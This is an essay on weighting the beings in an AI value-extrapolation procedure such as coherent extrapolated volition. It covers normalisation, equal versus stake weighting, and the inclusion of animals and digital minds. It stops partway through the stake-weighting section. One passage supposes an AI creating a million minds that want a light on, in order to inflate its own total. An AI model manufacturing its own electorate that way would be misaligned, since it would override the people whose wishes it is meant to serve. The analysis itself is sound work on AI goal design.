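# How to weight the beings included in a value-extrapolation procedure: by head, stake, welfare capacity or intensity

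## Where weights enter a procedure that extrapolates many beings' wishes

A value-extrapolation procedure is a method for giving an artificial intelligence (AI) its goals. The AI works out what a set of beings would want if they knew more and had reflected longer, then acts on the combined answer rather than on a list of values written by its designers. The best-known example is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's (2004) proposal that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should act on what humanity's extrapolated wishes agree on.

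The beings in a value-extrapolation procedure will not all want the same thing, so each needs a weight, the number that multiplies its preferences when the AI combines everybody's. The weight could be the same for every being, or it could depend on what a being stands to gain or lose, how much welfare it is capable of, or how strongly it prefers one outcome to another. The choice matters most when the procedure includes animals or digital minds as well as people, because a rule that seems harmless among humans may then let the preferences of chickens, or of software that someone can copy by the million, determine the outcome.

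### CEV in outline

Yudkowsky separates a person's volition from the person's decision. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. The full extrapolation covers what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. The last condition is there because people form their views in company, which a model of someone reasoning alone would miss.

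To do this, the AI would build a detailed model of each mind and work out what that mind would want after the improvements. Moret stresses in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that the AI would make these improvements only to the models, leaving the actual brains alone.

The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose wishes the AI extrapolates and combines. For Yudkowsky, it is humankind. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal in an online reference work on AI alignment, narrows it to humans now alive, each with equal weight. Moret would widen it to every sentient being, including future ones as they come into existence.

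The AI acts where the extrapolated wishes cohere and otherwise holds back. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want no AI to turn them into paperclips, so the AI prevents that, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so it doesn't intervene there. Yudkowsky required less agreement to rule out a narrow set of futures than to steer humanity into one, though he had already made these thresholds optional by the time he published the paper. He also meant CEV only as a starting point, and humanity's extrapolated wishes might first call for a different procedure altogether.

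*Positive Alignment* (2026) counts coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a precursor but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) objects that nobody can use CEV as a standard without first solving the whole extrapolation problem. Even if both doubts are sound, the weighting question still arises, as it does for any method that pools preferences, extrapolated or not.

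### From many wishes to one ranking

Taken in order, the procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the extrapolation base.
2. Extrapolate each being in it.
3. Put the resulting preferences on a common scale.
4. Give each being a weight.
5. Combine the weighted preferences into one ranking of the options.
6. Act on that ranking.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the choices behind such a list into standing (whose views the AI includes), measurement (how it finds out what those views are) and aggregation (how it combines many views into one). Baum argues that the designers have to make all three kinds of choice before the AI starts. Weighting belongs to aggregation, where he considers whether nonhumans should get less of a vote than humans.

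The steps overlap more than the list suggests. A being with a weight of zero adds nothing to the total, so a small enough weight effectively excludes a being without anyone having to defend the exclusion. A commenter on the Arbital page mixes standing and weight in an example where Alice wants equal weight for each living person, Bob wants it for every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate, and Carol, who is rich, wants weight to follow current influence in the world. Alice and Bob disagree about the base, while Carol may accept Alice's base entirely and disagree only about the weights. Step 3 also overlaps with another step. Baum notes that the strength of people's views is harder to measure than their rankings alone, and that aggregation must then compare those strengths between individuals.

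The simplest way to carry out steps 4 and 5 is a weighted sum:

W(x) = Σ wᵢ·uᵢ(x)

Here x is an option, uᵢ(x) measures how well x satisfies the extrapolated preferences of being i, and wᵢ is that being's weight. The AI multiplies each uᵢ(x) by wᵢ, adds the results over all the beings in the base to get W(x), and picks the option with the largest W(x).

The main argument for a weighted sum comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, which *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies to this case. The theorem assumes that each being is consistent, meaning that it chooses among gambles as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. It also assumes that the AI is consistent in the same way and never goes against a preference that every being shares. If there is at least one pair of options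 on which all the beings agree, the AI's ranking must then be a weighted sum of their utilities. One commenter on the post rejects the premise that the AI should be consistent, because a fair bargain between opposed parties may require a coin toss, which a consistent maximiser would never strictly prefer to both of its possible outcomes. Others reply that the AI need not protect every party from loss, or that the parties could toss the coin first to decide which consistent AI to build.

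The theorem requires one weight per being, the same on every subject. Another commenter gives an example of what can go wrong when weights vary by subject. Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, while Bob values them at 100 and 150. Both prefer the breast cancer cure. Suppose Alice's view counts double on breast cancer and Bob's counts double on prostate cancer, since each disease mostly affects one sex. The prostate cure then scores 10 + 200 = 210 and the breast cure 30 + 150 = 180, so the AI chooses the cure that neither of them prefers. Yudkowsky discounts wishes that are muddled, meaning self-contradictory, and a person can be muddled on one subject and clear on another. If the procedure adds up people's values, applying such a discount separately to each option could cause the same reversal.

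Baum observes that aggregation is unnecessary when everyone already agrees. Any positive weights then lead to the same choice. The choice of weights therefore matters less for CEV, which acts only on coherent wishes, but it still matters. Coherence in Yudkowsky's sense doesn't require unanimity and depends partly on how strongly people hold their wishes, so the AI still has to settle some disagreements, and the outcome of those depends on the weights.

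### Why "equal weights" means nothing without a scale

Setting every wᵢ to 1 does not avoid the problem, because a utility function has no natural unit. Its numbers represent a being's choices, including choices among gambles, and would represent them equally well if they were all doubled. Suppose there are two beings, Ada and Ben, and two options, x and y.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's utility | 10 | 4 |
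| Ben's utility | 0 | 5 |
| Sum, both weights 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Sum, Ben's utilities doubled | 10 | 14 |
| Sum, Ben's weight doubled instead | 10 | 14 |

With both weights at 1, the AI picks x. If Ben's utilities are rewritten as 0 and 10, it picks y, even though Ben wants the same things as before and would accept and refuse exactly the same bets. The last row gives the same totals because w·(2u) = (2w)·u. Changing the scale of someone's utilities has the same effect as changing their weight, so anyone free to choose the scales can produce whatever ratio of influence they like while truthfully reporting that all the weights are equal.

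Adding a constant is harmless by comparison. If Ben's utilities both rise by 100, so do both totals, and the ranking stays put. (That holds only while the same beings are in the base whichever option the AI takes. If an option brings new beings into the sum, their zero point matters as well.)

So equal weights first need a normalisation, a rule for rescaling each being's preferences to a common measure. A common rule assigns 0 to a being's worst option and 1 to its best. Ada and Ben then each give 1 to their favourite and 0 to the other option, so x and y tie. With only two options, this normalisation keeps only which one each being prefers, so the sum is a head count.

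Rescaling each being's preferences to run from 0 to 1 keeps more information when there are more options, but the result then depends on which options are listed. Suppose a third option, z, is catastrophic for Ada (−20 on her original scale) and middling for Ben (2.5). Ada's original scale now runs from −20 to 10, so after rescaling she gives x a 1 and y a 0.8. The totals are 1 for x and 1.8 for y, so y wins. If z is instead catastrophic for Ben (−20) and equal to y for Ada, x wins by 1.8 to 1. In both cases z changes the result though it is nobody's first choice. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) embraces this dependence and lets the social ranking vary with the options available. A superintelligence's options include close to everything physically possible, so a designer would have to decide whether each being's 0 is the worst option under discussion or the worst fate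 anyone could devise for that being.

Other normalisations are available, and switching between them shifts influence. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) offers a present-day example. The method represents each stakeholder's views on transplant policy as a list of numbers, one for each feature of an outcome, rescales every list to the same geometric length (the square root of the sum of squares), and averages the lists. The paper notes that one could equally make each list add up to 1. Under the geometric rule, a stakeholder who cares about only one feature has the list (1, 0), and one who cares equally about two has (0.71, 0.71). Under the other rule, their lists are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Although both rules treat everyone alike, moving from the second to the first multiplies the two-feature stakeholder's influence by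 about 1.4 and leaves the one-feature stakeholder's unchanged.

Economists have long known about the gap. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend a version of Harsanyi's argument but grant that it yields a weighted sum and does not show that the weights are equal. Mongin (1994) quotes an older complaint by the economist Amartya Sen, who wanted weights that do not depend on the utility functions they multiply. The weights in Harsanyi's theorem do depend on those functions. If we pick a different but equally accurate function for Ben, his weight must change to compensate.

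Measuring each being against something outside all of them would close the gap. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) try to specify what that would be. Suppose adding t units of some good, possibly an abstract one, raises everyone's utility by t. Then a utility difference of t means the same for each person, so their utilities share a unit. This is a substantive restriction, and it affects the planner's choice in their example of three households and two tax reforms that raise the same revenue. Measured in a unit the households share, the total loss is about 0.65 under the first reform and 0.88 under the second, so the planner picks the first. Measured in money at fixed reference prices, the losses are 1.55 and 1.31, so the planner picks the second. Both calculations use the same preferences and give every household a weight of 1. Caradonna and Raines reject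 the money version because its figures are not based on a common unit of utility.

That is progress, but it leaves more than one possible scale. When beings choose consistently among gambles, several shared units can exist. Harsanyi's sum uses one. Relative utilitarianism, which adds utilities after putting each on a 0-to-1 scale, uses another, and the Nash rule, which adds logarithms, uses a third. Caradonna and Raines find that the social ranking generally changes with the unit, and that choosing among the valid units requires further economic or moral argument.

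### Four rules for weight and scale

Since weight and scale do the same work, a weighting scheme has to fix both. The four schemes do it as follows.

- Equal weighting puts every being's preferences on the same normalised scale, such as 0 for its worst option and 1 for its best, and gives each being the same per-head weight.
- Stake weighting starts from the same scale and makes each being's weight proportional to its stake, the difference the decision makes to that being, measured between the options on offer.
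- Capacity weighting multiplies each being's normalised preferences by its estimated welfare range, the distance between the best and worst welfare it can have at a time, usually stated relative to a human's.
- Intensity weighting sets every weight to 1 but skips the squeeze into a 0-to-1 scale, placing each being's preferences on a shared scale of intensity, so that a preference counts for more the more strongly the being holds it.

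Weighting by stake, capacity or intensity explicitly requires interpersonal comparisons, which are judgements that one being's gain or preference is larger than another's (the term also covers comparisons across species). Equal weighting makes such a comparison implicitly. Putting a person and a shrimp each on a scale from 0 to 1 treats the distance from worst to best as the same for both, which is as strong an assumption as those the other methods make. One can defend equal weighting as a fair way to share influence, without claiming anything about how much each being gains, but that is still a choice that the arithmetic can't settle.

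### What a weight is a weight on

A being's weight is a setting in a calculation, and it can differ between beings of the same moral status. Moral status concerns whether, and on some views how much, a being matters for its own sake. Philosophers disagree about what confers it. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, describes a drift from the view that only rational agents have moral standing towards the view that sentience is enough. (Baum uses "standing" more narrowly, to mean only a place in the procedure.) Two people matter equally, but stake weighting gives one of them far less say over a decision that barely affects her. In Baum's example of copied AIs, each copy might have every claim that the original has, but a designer might still hesitate to give each copy a full weight, since whoever makes the most copies would then control the outcome.

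Arbital's reasons for its choice of base also have little to do with status. Living humans are an obvious group to agree on, and they can object if left out. The physicist Leo Szilard is dead and cannot object. Under Arbital's proposal, the living would decide whether to include him, which isn't a judgment about how much he mattered.

A weight can multiply either a being's wishes or its welfare, meaning how well its life goes for it, and this further ambiguity causes more trouble in practice. Extrapolation yields wishes, which concern far more than the wisher's own life. If a woman wants hens to live free of cages, her wish counts in CEV even if she never meets a hen and her own life goes no better when the wish is fulfilled.

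This lets animals count indirectly, through humans' wishes. Suppose each of N humans wants their own welfare plus a fraction a of a hen's welfare. When the humans' wishes are added up, the hen's welfare has a total weight of N·a. If ten humans each count it at a tenth, its total weight is 1, the same as if the hen were in the base with full weight and the humans did not care about it. If they do not care and the hen is outside the base, the weight is 0. If they care and the hen is also in the base, wanting only its own welfare, its welfare is counted twice.

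Moret objects that CEV would count the interests of animals and digital minds only so far as humans, after reflection, wanted it to, so those interests would not count if humans did not care. He asks what we would think of a procedure that extrapolated only men's wishes, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built the AI, and trusted them to care about the rest of us. Given how humans treat farmed animals now, he sees less reason to trust humans to care about animals. Arbital's reply is that people who want animals protected can use part of their own influence to protect them, and that a small group who feel strongly should be able to prevail if most others are close to indifferent. On a 0-to-1 scale, the more room a person gives the hens, the less remains for everything else she wants.

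Counting animals' own wishes is a different remedy from giving weight to their welfare. Arbital warns that extrapolated animals might want very strange things, and imagines them voting to become god-emperors who rule over other suffering animals. A term for a hen's welfare avoids this risk because it measures only how well the hen's life goes. But then someone has to decide what makes a hen's life good, and extrapolation was attractive because it spared the designers such questions. Moret accepts that a squirrel's extrapolated wishes may be weird but holds that this is no reason to leave squirrels out. He argues that any sentient being at least wants good experiences and wants to be free of bad ones.

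Very simple minds may wish for almost nothing beyond their own welfare, in which case weighting their wishes would be much the same as weighting their welfare. After enough extrapolation, the two could differ, because a being might also have considered views on matters such as the fate of distant galaxies. A welfare range measures how good or bad a being's life can be for that being, and it is far from obvious why this should determine how much those views count.

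## Equal weight for every included being

Economists study this scheme under the name relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it from a set of axioms, and others have since derived it in different ways. It has two steps. The AI first rescales each being's utilities so that they run from 0 to 1:

vᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − worstᵢ) / (bestᵢ − worstᵢ)

Here worstᵢ and bestᵢ are the utilities that being i assigns to its least and most preferred options. The AI then adds the rescaled numbers, with a weight of 1 on each:

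W(x) = Σ vᵢ(x)

A being that is indifferent between all the options has no distance between its best and worst options to rescale. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* gives it 0 for every option, so it has no effect on the result. But if a being cares even slightly about one thing, such as whether a certain light is on, rescaling stretches that preference to the full range from 0 to 1, and the being counts for as much as anyone. If it then stops caring about the light, it loses all its influence at once.

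If Ada's rescaled score for an option is 0.8, she finds it exactly as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of her best option and a 20% chance of her worst. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, measure how strongly she prefers one option to another by the difference between two such probabilities. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, use the weights to find the rate at which the AI would trade Ada's chance of getting her best option rather than her worst for Ben's chance of getting his. Under equal weighting, the AI would always give up one percentage point of Ada's chance to raise Ben's by one percentage point, whoever they are and whatever they want.

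The result then depends heavily on which options set the 0 and the 1. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* discusses an example by Pearce in which somebody must choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four of them get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth has a fatal illness, which y cures and x does not. If x and y alone set the scale, each child's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0, so x wins by 4 to 1. If the scale covers every possible option, including ones in which one of the other four children dies, losing a toy lowers a child's score by perhaps 0.001, so x still scores about 4 while y scores almost 5. Dhillon and Mertens use the wider scale, which gives the sensible answer here.

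A drawback of the wider scale is that adding or deleting an option can change the result, even when everybody prefers some other option to the one added or deleted. Arrow noticed this in 1951, according to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024). The catastrophic option z changed Ada and Ben's choice in this way.

### What the axioms rule out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in his impossibility theorem that no method of turning individual rankings into a social ranking can meet a handful of reasonable-sounding conditions together. One of these conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how each individual ranks those two. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) gives an example of why this is too strict. One person rates f at 1 and g at 0, another rates f at 0 and g at 1, and both rate a compromise h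 at α. Arrow's condition forces the same social ranking for every α strictly between 0 and 1, although h looks like a very bad compromise at 0.01 and an excellent one at 0.99. Adding the two people's ratings with equal weight gives h a total of 2α and f and g a total of 1 each, so h ranks first whenever α is above 0.5.

Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's condition so that the strength of preferences can affect the outcome. Four of their axioms matter most for a value-extrapolation procedure.

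- Anonymity: if two beings swapped preferences, the AI's ranking would stay the same. This rules out any weight that attaches to who a being is, so a programmer can't count for more than a bystander, or a human for more than a hen.
- Independence of redundant alternatives: an option is redundant if some other option, possibly a gamble, is exactly as good for every being. When beings change their minds about redundant options, and those options stay redundant, the AI's ranking of the rest must not move. Börgers and Choo use a close relative of this axiom to rule out paternalism, such as giving Ben less weight because he has bad taste.
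- Monotonicity: Brandl's version applies when society is indifferent between two options and a being who had no preferences at all comes to prefer one of them. Society must then prefer it too. This rules out ignoring the newcomer.
- Continuity: a tiny change in what beings want should not make the weights jump. Without this axiom, as Börgers and Choo point out, the others would allow a being's weight to depend on how many beings share its preferences.

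Continuity matters a great deal for digital minds, because copies of a mind start out wanting the same things. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* observes that Dhillon and Mertens's result does not cover cases where some individuals have identical or exactly opposed preferences. Börgers and Choo's theorem also excludes identical preferences, since it requires every individual to have some choice that matters to nobody else. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* uses plainer axioms that cover every combination of preferences, as long as there are at least 2n + 4 possible options for n beings. It arrives at the same sum as before, so thirty beings who want exactly the same things count thirty times.

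### The case for one weight each

None of this shows that anyone ought to accept the axioms. Börgers and Choo offer theirs as a description of how a planner might choose, and expressly set aside how a planner should choose. Karni and Weymark do make a moral claim, but a modest one. If Ada prefers x to y exactly as strongly as Ben prefers y to x, and everyone else is indifferent, then the AI should be indifferent too. Adding this to Harsanyi's conditions, together with the assumption that each person has some choice that matters only to that person, yields equal weights for the whole population. This approach is attractive because most of us can judge a conflict between two people more confidently than one among eight billion.

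Another argument for equal weight is political, since whoever builds the AI could reserve extra weight for themselves. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004, in a passage Baum quotes, that programmers have no prior claim to a larger vote than anyone else. On Arbital he illustrates this with seven people. Fred pays for the project, Grace works on it and Evelyn decides not to oppose it. The AI gives their wishes the same weight as those of Alice, Bob, Carol and Dennis, who had no part in it.

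Yudkowsky adds a safeguard in case, for example, nine people in ten favour, even after extrapolation, a world where they may own artificial people as slaves. The AI extrapolates the project's contributors separately, weighted by how much each contributed, and lets them accept or reject the result of extrapolating everyone, but not edit it. If they reject it, the AI removes from the base whatever parts of people's decision-making would ignore the welfare of others given unchecked power, and tries again. If they reject the second result, it shuts down. The contributors therefore get no larger vote, but they share a veto in which their weights are unequal. Anyone who defends CEV because it treats builders and bystanders alike has to explain why giving builders a veto is different from giving them a larger vote.

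Equal weights also prevent people from gaining extra influence by being more vocal. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from users who talked to it on Twitter, and a small, persistent group taught it obscenities. Baum thinks giving each individual one vote might have produced something better, but warns that the same principle lets a majority oppress a minority.

The last argument is about what people could agree on before the AI exists. A Schelling point is a choice that people converge on without negotiating, because each expects the others to pick it. Yudkowsky thinks that giving everyone now alive equal weight is such a choice. A commenter on the Arbital page doubts it, because equal weight for every human who has ever lived looks natural to some people, and weight for future generations looks natural to others. The commenter also finds equal weights an odd way to stop people fighting over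 the AI, because they take away most of the influence that researchers, investors and regulators have today. The commenter compares this to the position of a newly appointed world dictator who wants to be fair, and who would face justified complaints either for sharing out everything equally or for leaving all property where it is.

That is a good objection to equality as a way of securing peace. It is a weaker objection to the argument from impartiality, since having influence today is not in itself a reason to deserve it tomorrow.

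### An insect's scale and a person's

Karni and Weymark grant that their measure treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction rests on ethics, not scientific proof. This assumption is easier to accept when the procedure includes only humans than when it also includes insects.

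Suppose a family of four wants to build a house where an ants' nest stands. Going without the house would lower each person from 0.8 to 0.7 on a scale from their worst possible outcome to their best, a combined loss of 0.4. Losing the nest would lower one ant from 0.6 to 0.1 on its own scale. The ant's loss of 0.5 is larger than the family's, so the AI protects the nest even if it counts only that ant.

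Equal weighting gives an ant that cares dimly about a few things the same distance from 0 to 1 as a person who cares intensely about hundreds, for the same reason that it gave the being with the light that distance. The ant could therefore lose half of that distance, however little and dimly it wants. If anything, the ant has an advantage. A person's scale has to cover torture, bereavement and the fate of her grandchildren, so losing a house moves her only a short way down it. An ant's scale may cover almost nothing besides its nest, so losing the nest could move the ant most of the way to 0.

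Baum doubts that one vote per individual makes sense once bacteria have standing. An obvious fix is to give beings with simpler minds less of a vote, though he recognizes that, by the same reasoning, humans would have to accept less influence than posthumans or a superintelligence. Some people will be happy with that conclusion, but it departs greatly from the impartiality that made equal weights attractive.

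### Whether to include other animals

An extrapolation base limited to living humans excludes ants. On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives three replies to people who ask why CEV should not extrapolate all mammals.

The first is that we could be wrong about mammals. Writing them into the base would make the mistake permanent, whereas a humans-only procedure can correct itself. If nearly all of us would decide on reflection that mammals deserve a say, our extrapolated wishes will give them one. If we would not, Yudkowsky thinks the argument for including them unconditionally was unsound.

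He also replies that caring about an animal's welfare is different from wanting its extrapolated wishes to steer the future, since those wishes might be as strange as those of the god-emperors he imagines. His other reply is that including animals is unfair to people with other causes, such as Alice. It would spare people who care about animals from using their own influence to protect them, and the designers have no particular reason to favour those people over her.

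Yudkowsky sees that the project's contributors could use the first two replies to leave out the rest of humanity. They could argue that including everyone might be a mistake, and that if it isn't, their own extrapolated wishes will bring everyone in. They could also argue that other people's extrapolated wishes might contain some horror. He also asks why one should not extrapolate the animals' wishes first and let the contributors veto the result, as they may do with humanity's. That leaves the reply about fairness, which is that mammals neither sponsor the project nor permit it, and won't get angry at being left out.

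Yudkowsky includes babies and tribes that have never heard of AI. His reasons are that ignoring powerless living people seems like something a jerk would do, that they will be around in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offence, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. The first two reasons apply about as well to a hen as to a baby.

Moret builds his alternative, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, on this point. It has the AI pursue what all sentient beings it could affect, present and future, would agree that they want if they reflected for much longer in better conditions. He answers each of the replies. He argues that uncertainty about mammals is a reason to include them, because a chance of harming someone is worse than no chance, and so the base should include every entity with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. He considers strange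 wishes a smaller danger than neglect, and argues that if predators' extrapolated wishes favoured predation on a vast scale, the wishes of the prey would oppose it. On fairness, he cites a familiar principle in democratic theory that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, which would include animals. He adds that earlier generations would have seen nothing unfair in leaving out many powerless humans, so our own sense of who it would be rude to exclude is a poor guide. He answers the appeal to simplicity by noting that extrapolating one person's volition would be simpler still.

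He also argues against the idea that humans' wishes can protect animals as well as including them would. Yudkowsky sees animals' strange wishes as a threat if animals are in the base, which implies that including them changes what the AI does. If it does, animals outside the base cannot expect the same consideration as animals inside it.

Moret mostly wins the exchange on consistency. His argument about uncertainty is less convincing, because it assumes that including an entity has no downside. Under equal weighting, every entity that the AI includes by mistake reduces the influence of those that really are sentient, and a base that admits anything with a small chance of sentience may contain a great many mistakes.

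The larger gap is that Moret says whom to include but never fixes the weights. He doesn't say whether an insect counts for as much as a person, or whether a program that is probably not sentient counts for as much as one that certainly is. Some of his arguments depend on the weights. He expects the victims of a future full of suffering to prevail because there would be so many of them and because the wish to escape agony may be the strongest a being can have. On a 0-to-1 scale, the strength of that wish can add at most 1 per victim, the same as a predator's contrary wish, so under equal weights the victims' protection comes from their numbers. Moret acknowledges that his proposal could go wrong if an AI includes digital minds, creates many of them and then accidentally gives their suffering the wrong weight.

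### How copying wins votes

Equal weight protects victims when they are numerous, but it also rewards anyone who can create more beings, which is easy with digital minds. Moret, citing 2021 work by Shulman and Bostrom, expects copying a digital mind to take far fewer resources, relative to running it, than human reproduction does. Baum argues that giving every copy an equal vote would let the copies outvote everyone else, but that giving them none would disenfranchise a population merely because it is large. He compares the latter to the white minority's exclusion of the black majority in apartheid South Africa. Bacteria also outnumber humans, but only AI could combine such numbers with minds at least as sophisticated as ours.

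Suppose a hundred people and one digital mind must choose between a nature reserve and a data centre. Sixty people want the reserve. Forty people and the digital mind want the data centre. With only two options, the sum is a head count, so the reserve wins by 60 to 41. The mind's owner needs to make only twenty copies of it for the data centre to win by 61 to 60. Suppose the owner makes twenty-nine, for thirty instances in all.

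| How the AI counts | Reserve | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| No copies | 60 | 41 |
| Thirty instances, full weight each | 60 | 70 |
| Base frozen before the copying | 60 | 41 |
| One vote shared among the thirty | 60 | 41 |
| Fixed blocks: people 90%, digital minds 10% | 54% | 46% |
| Fixed blocks: half each | 30% | 70% |

No human has changed their mind, and the digital mind wants what it wanted before. The owner didn't have to persuade, bribe or deceive anyone.

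Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes copying as one of several ways to manipulate the outcome by changing who is in the base. Governments have tried to enlarge favoured groups through fertility policy and to shrink others through forced sterilisation. The crudest method is murder, as in one of his scenarios, where a country spends its money on AI and builds a system that follows the values of everyone alive. A rival that has spent its money on weapons then kills the first country's population, and the AI goes on to serve the survivors. He adds that mass-produced minds may share a weakness, so one cyberattack could alter the values of a whole bloc of voters at once.

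### Four remedies for copying

The simplest remedy is to freeze the base at a date, so that copies made afterwards have no vote. In the example, the reserve then wins again. But if people know the date in advance, they have a strong incentive to make copies before it. A date in the past would avoid this, and would also remove the reward for killing rivals, provided the AI could still model the dead well enough to extrapolate them.

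Fixing the base at a date denies a vote to children born later and to new digital minds, even those that nobody created for political purposes. Baum warns that an AI that counts only the present generation may let it use up resources and leave the damage to later generations, which could be far more numerous than ours. No date is neutral, either. Baum observes that Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of humanity today if others had not killed so many of them, and that they tend to value nonhumans and future generations more than other populations do. A base fixed this year would permanently carry the effects of those killings into the AI's values.

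Dividing one vote among the copies gives each of the thirty instances a weight of 1/30. To do this, the AI needs a test for what counts as a copy, and both of the obvious tests conflict with the axioms. One test groups minds that have the same preferences. Two humans who happened to agree about everything would then have to share a vote, and a newcomer who joined a like-minded group would add nothing to the total, which violates monotonicity. The test also violates continuity, because the thirty instances would go from one vote between them to thirty if each developed some trivial taste of its own. An owner could produce these tastes on purpose.

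The AI could instead assign votes by descent, so that all the minds copied from one original share its vote, however much they have diverged since. That breaks anonymity, because a being's weight now depends on where it came from. It also seems unjust to a copy that has spent fifty years leading its own life. The rule also stops only literal copying. An owner who trains thirty new minds from scratch to want data centres still gets thirty votes, because those minds have no common ancestor.

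A fixed block gives each kind of being a set share of the total, which its members split. Baum's example is the United States Senate, where every state has two senators whatever its population. With fixed blocks, copying a digital mind takes influence from other digital minds but doesn't change the humans' share. But someone has to choose the shares, and that choice decides the outcome in the example. The data centre wins whenever the digital block is larger than one sixth of the total, even if the block contains a single, uncopied mind. Someone must also draw the lines between blocks, which invites the same abuse as drawing electoral districts. And whoever makes the most copies still controls the digital block.

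Under Moret's remedy, the AI does at each moment what would best fulfil the extrapolated wishes of the sentient beings that exist at that moment. If its action brings new beings into existence, they join the base before the AI decides again. He contrasts this with a rule under which the AI would fulfil the wishes of everyone who will exist after its action. That AI could create a million minds that want only to have a certain light on, switch on the light, and add a million to its total regardless of what happened to everyone else. Under Moret's rule, only the beings already in the base have a say in whether those minds are created, and they have reason to refuse because they know that any newcomers will get votes.

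This works well against an AI that would otherwise create its own electorate, but less well against the owner in the example. If the owner makes the copies before the AI first counts, or somewhere the AI doesn't control, then thirty instances exist at the moment of decision and the data centre wins by 70 to 60. If the copying has to go through the AI, the sixty people who want the reserve can foresee the result and block it, 60 to 41. But the rule also lets any majority, even a majority of one on a single day, make its preference permanent. The sixty could ask for a thousand digital minds that love nature reserves, after which the data centre could not win even if every human came to favour it.

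Each remedy depends on a judgement about which ways of adding to the base are legitimate. A couple who have three children and an owner who makes three copies both add three beings, but most people would want the AI to treat the two cases differently. Baum argues that this judgement can't come from society's combined values, because those values depend on who has been added or removed. If only the living count, even killing a voter breaks no rule of the count, so the objection to it has to come from the law or another part of ethics. He suggests a hybrid, in which an independent standard, such as total experienced welfare, limits what the combined wishes can bring about. Yampolskiy, whose view Baum reports, would rather never build machines that merit a vote. That would forgo whatever such minds could contribute, and it wouldn't stop people from changing the base through fertility policy,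 forced sterilisation or murder.

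## Weight in proportion to what each being stands to gain or lose

If every being gets one vote on an AI's choice between two options, a being that is barely affected counts as much as one whose life depends on the result. Stake weighting instead makes each being's weight proportional to the difference the decision makes to it. The idea comes from democratic theory, where philosophers reached it while trying to settle who should vote on which decisions.

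### From having a say to having more of one

*The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) describes a hypothetical US referendum on where to test nuclear bombs. Fallout from a test in the Nevada desert would harm Americans, while fallout from a test near the Mexican border would blow into Mexico. All US citizens can vote, and most choose the border, but the people in Mexico who would breathe the fallout have no vote.

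The all-affected principle is a popular explanation of what went wrong. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) states its general form, that a person should have a say on a decision if and only if it affects her interests. Moret relies on much the same idea to include animals in the extrapolation base.

Taken literally, the principle gives nearly everybody a say in nearly everything. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, list Goodin (*Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*) among those who endorse it anyway. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one, but that it makes the principle useless for drawing boundaries between electorates. The paper adds that if people have a say because of their interests, it is far from obvious that their say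 should be equal.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that power over any decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it. This principle determines both who takes part and how much they count. Someone with no stake gets no power, however strongly she feels about the decision. If only one person has a stake, as each of us does in our own thoughts, that person gets all the power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey therefore treat basic rights as an application of their principle, whereas many theorists treat them as limits on democracy. They think equal votes are acceptable when stakes are roughly equal, as in a national election.

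A stake in this sense is the difference between what a being gets under each option. The political theorist David Miller objected that if group X must choose between a policy that harms group Y and one that leaves Y as it was, we can't tell whether Y should vote until we know which policy will win. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, replies that we should compare the policies with each other, not with the status quo. If Y gets −10 under one policy and 0 under the other, Y has 10 at stake whichever wins. If X gets 10 and 5, X has 5 at stake, so Y should have twice as much say as X.

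Critics also object that the principle would require a new electorate for every decision. Arrhenius answers that an ideal may be correct even if no country could apply it directly. An AI with a detailed model of every mind could come much closer to applying it, by including every sentient being in the base and recalculating the weights for each decision. A being with no weight in one decision could then have most of the weight in the next.

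### The result for two options

Berndt Rasmussen (2013), in *Democracy and the Common Good*, describes a pub with one television. The customers vote on whether to show football or golf, whether to charge for entry in return for cheaper drinks, and whether to allow smoking. A third of them are desperate to see the football, another third refuse to pay an entrance fee, and the rest are allergic to smoke. On each question, the other two thirds mildly prefer the opposite. Majorities vote for golf, an entrance fee and smoking, so none of the customers come.

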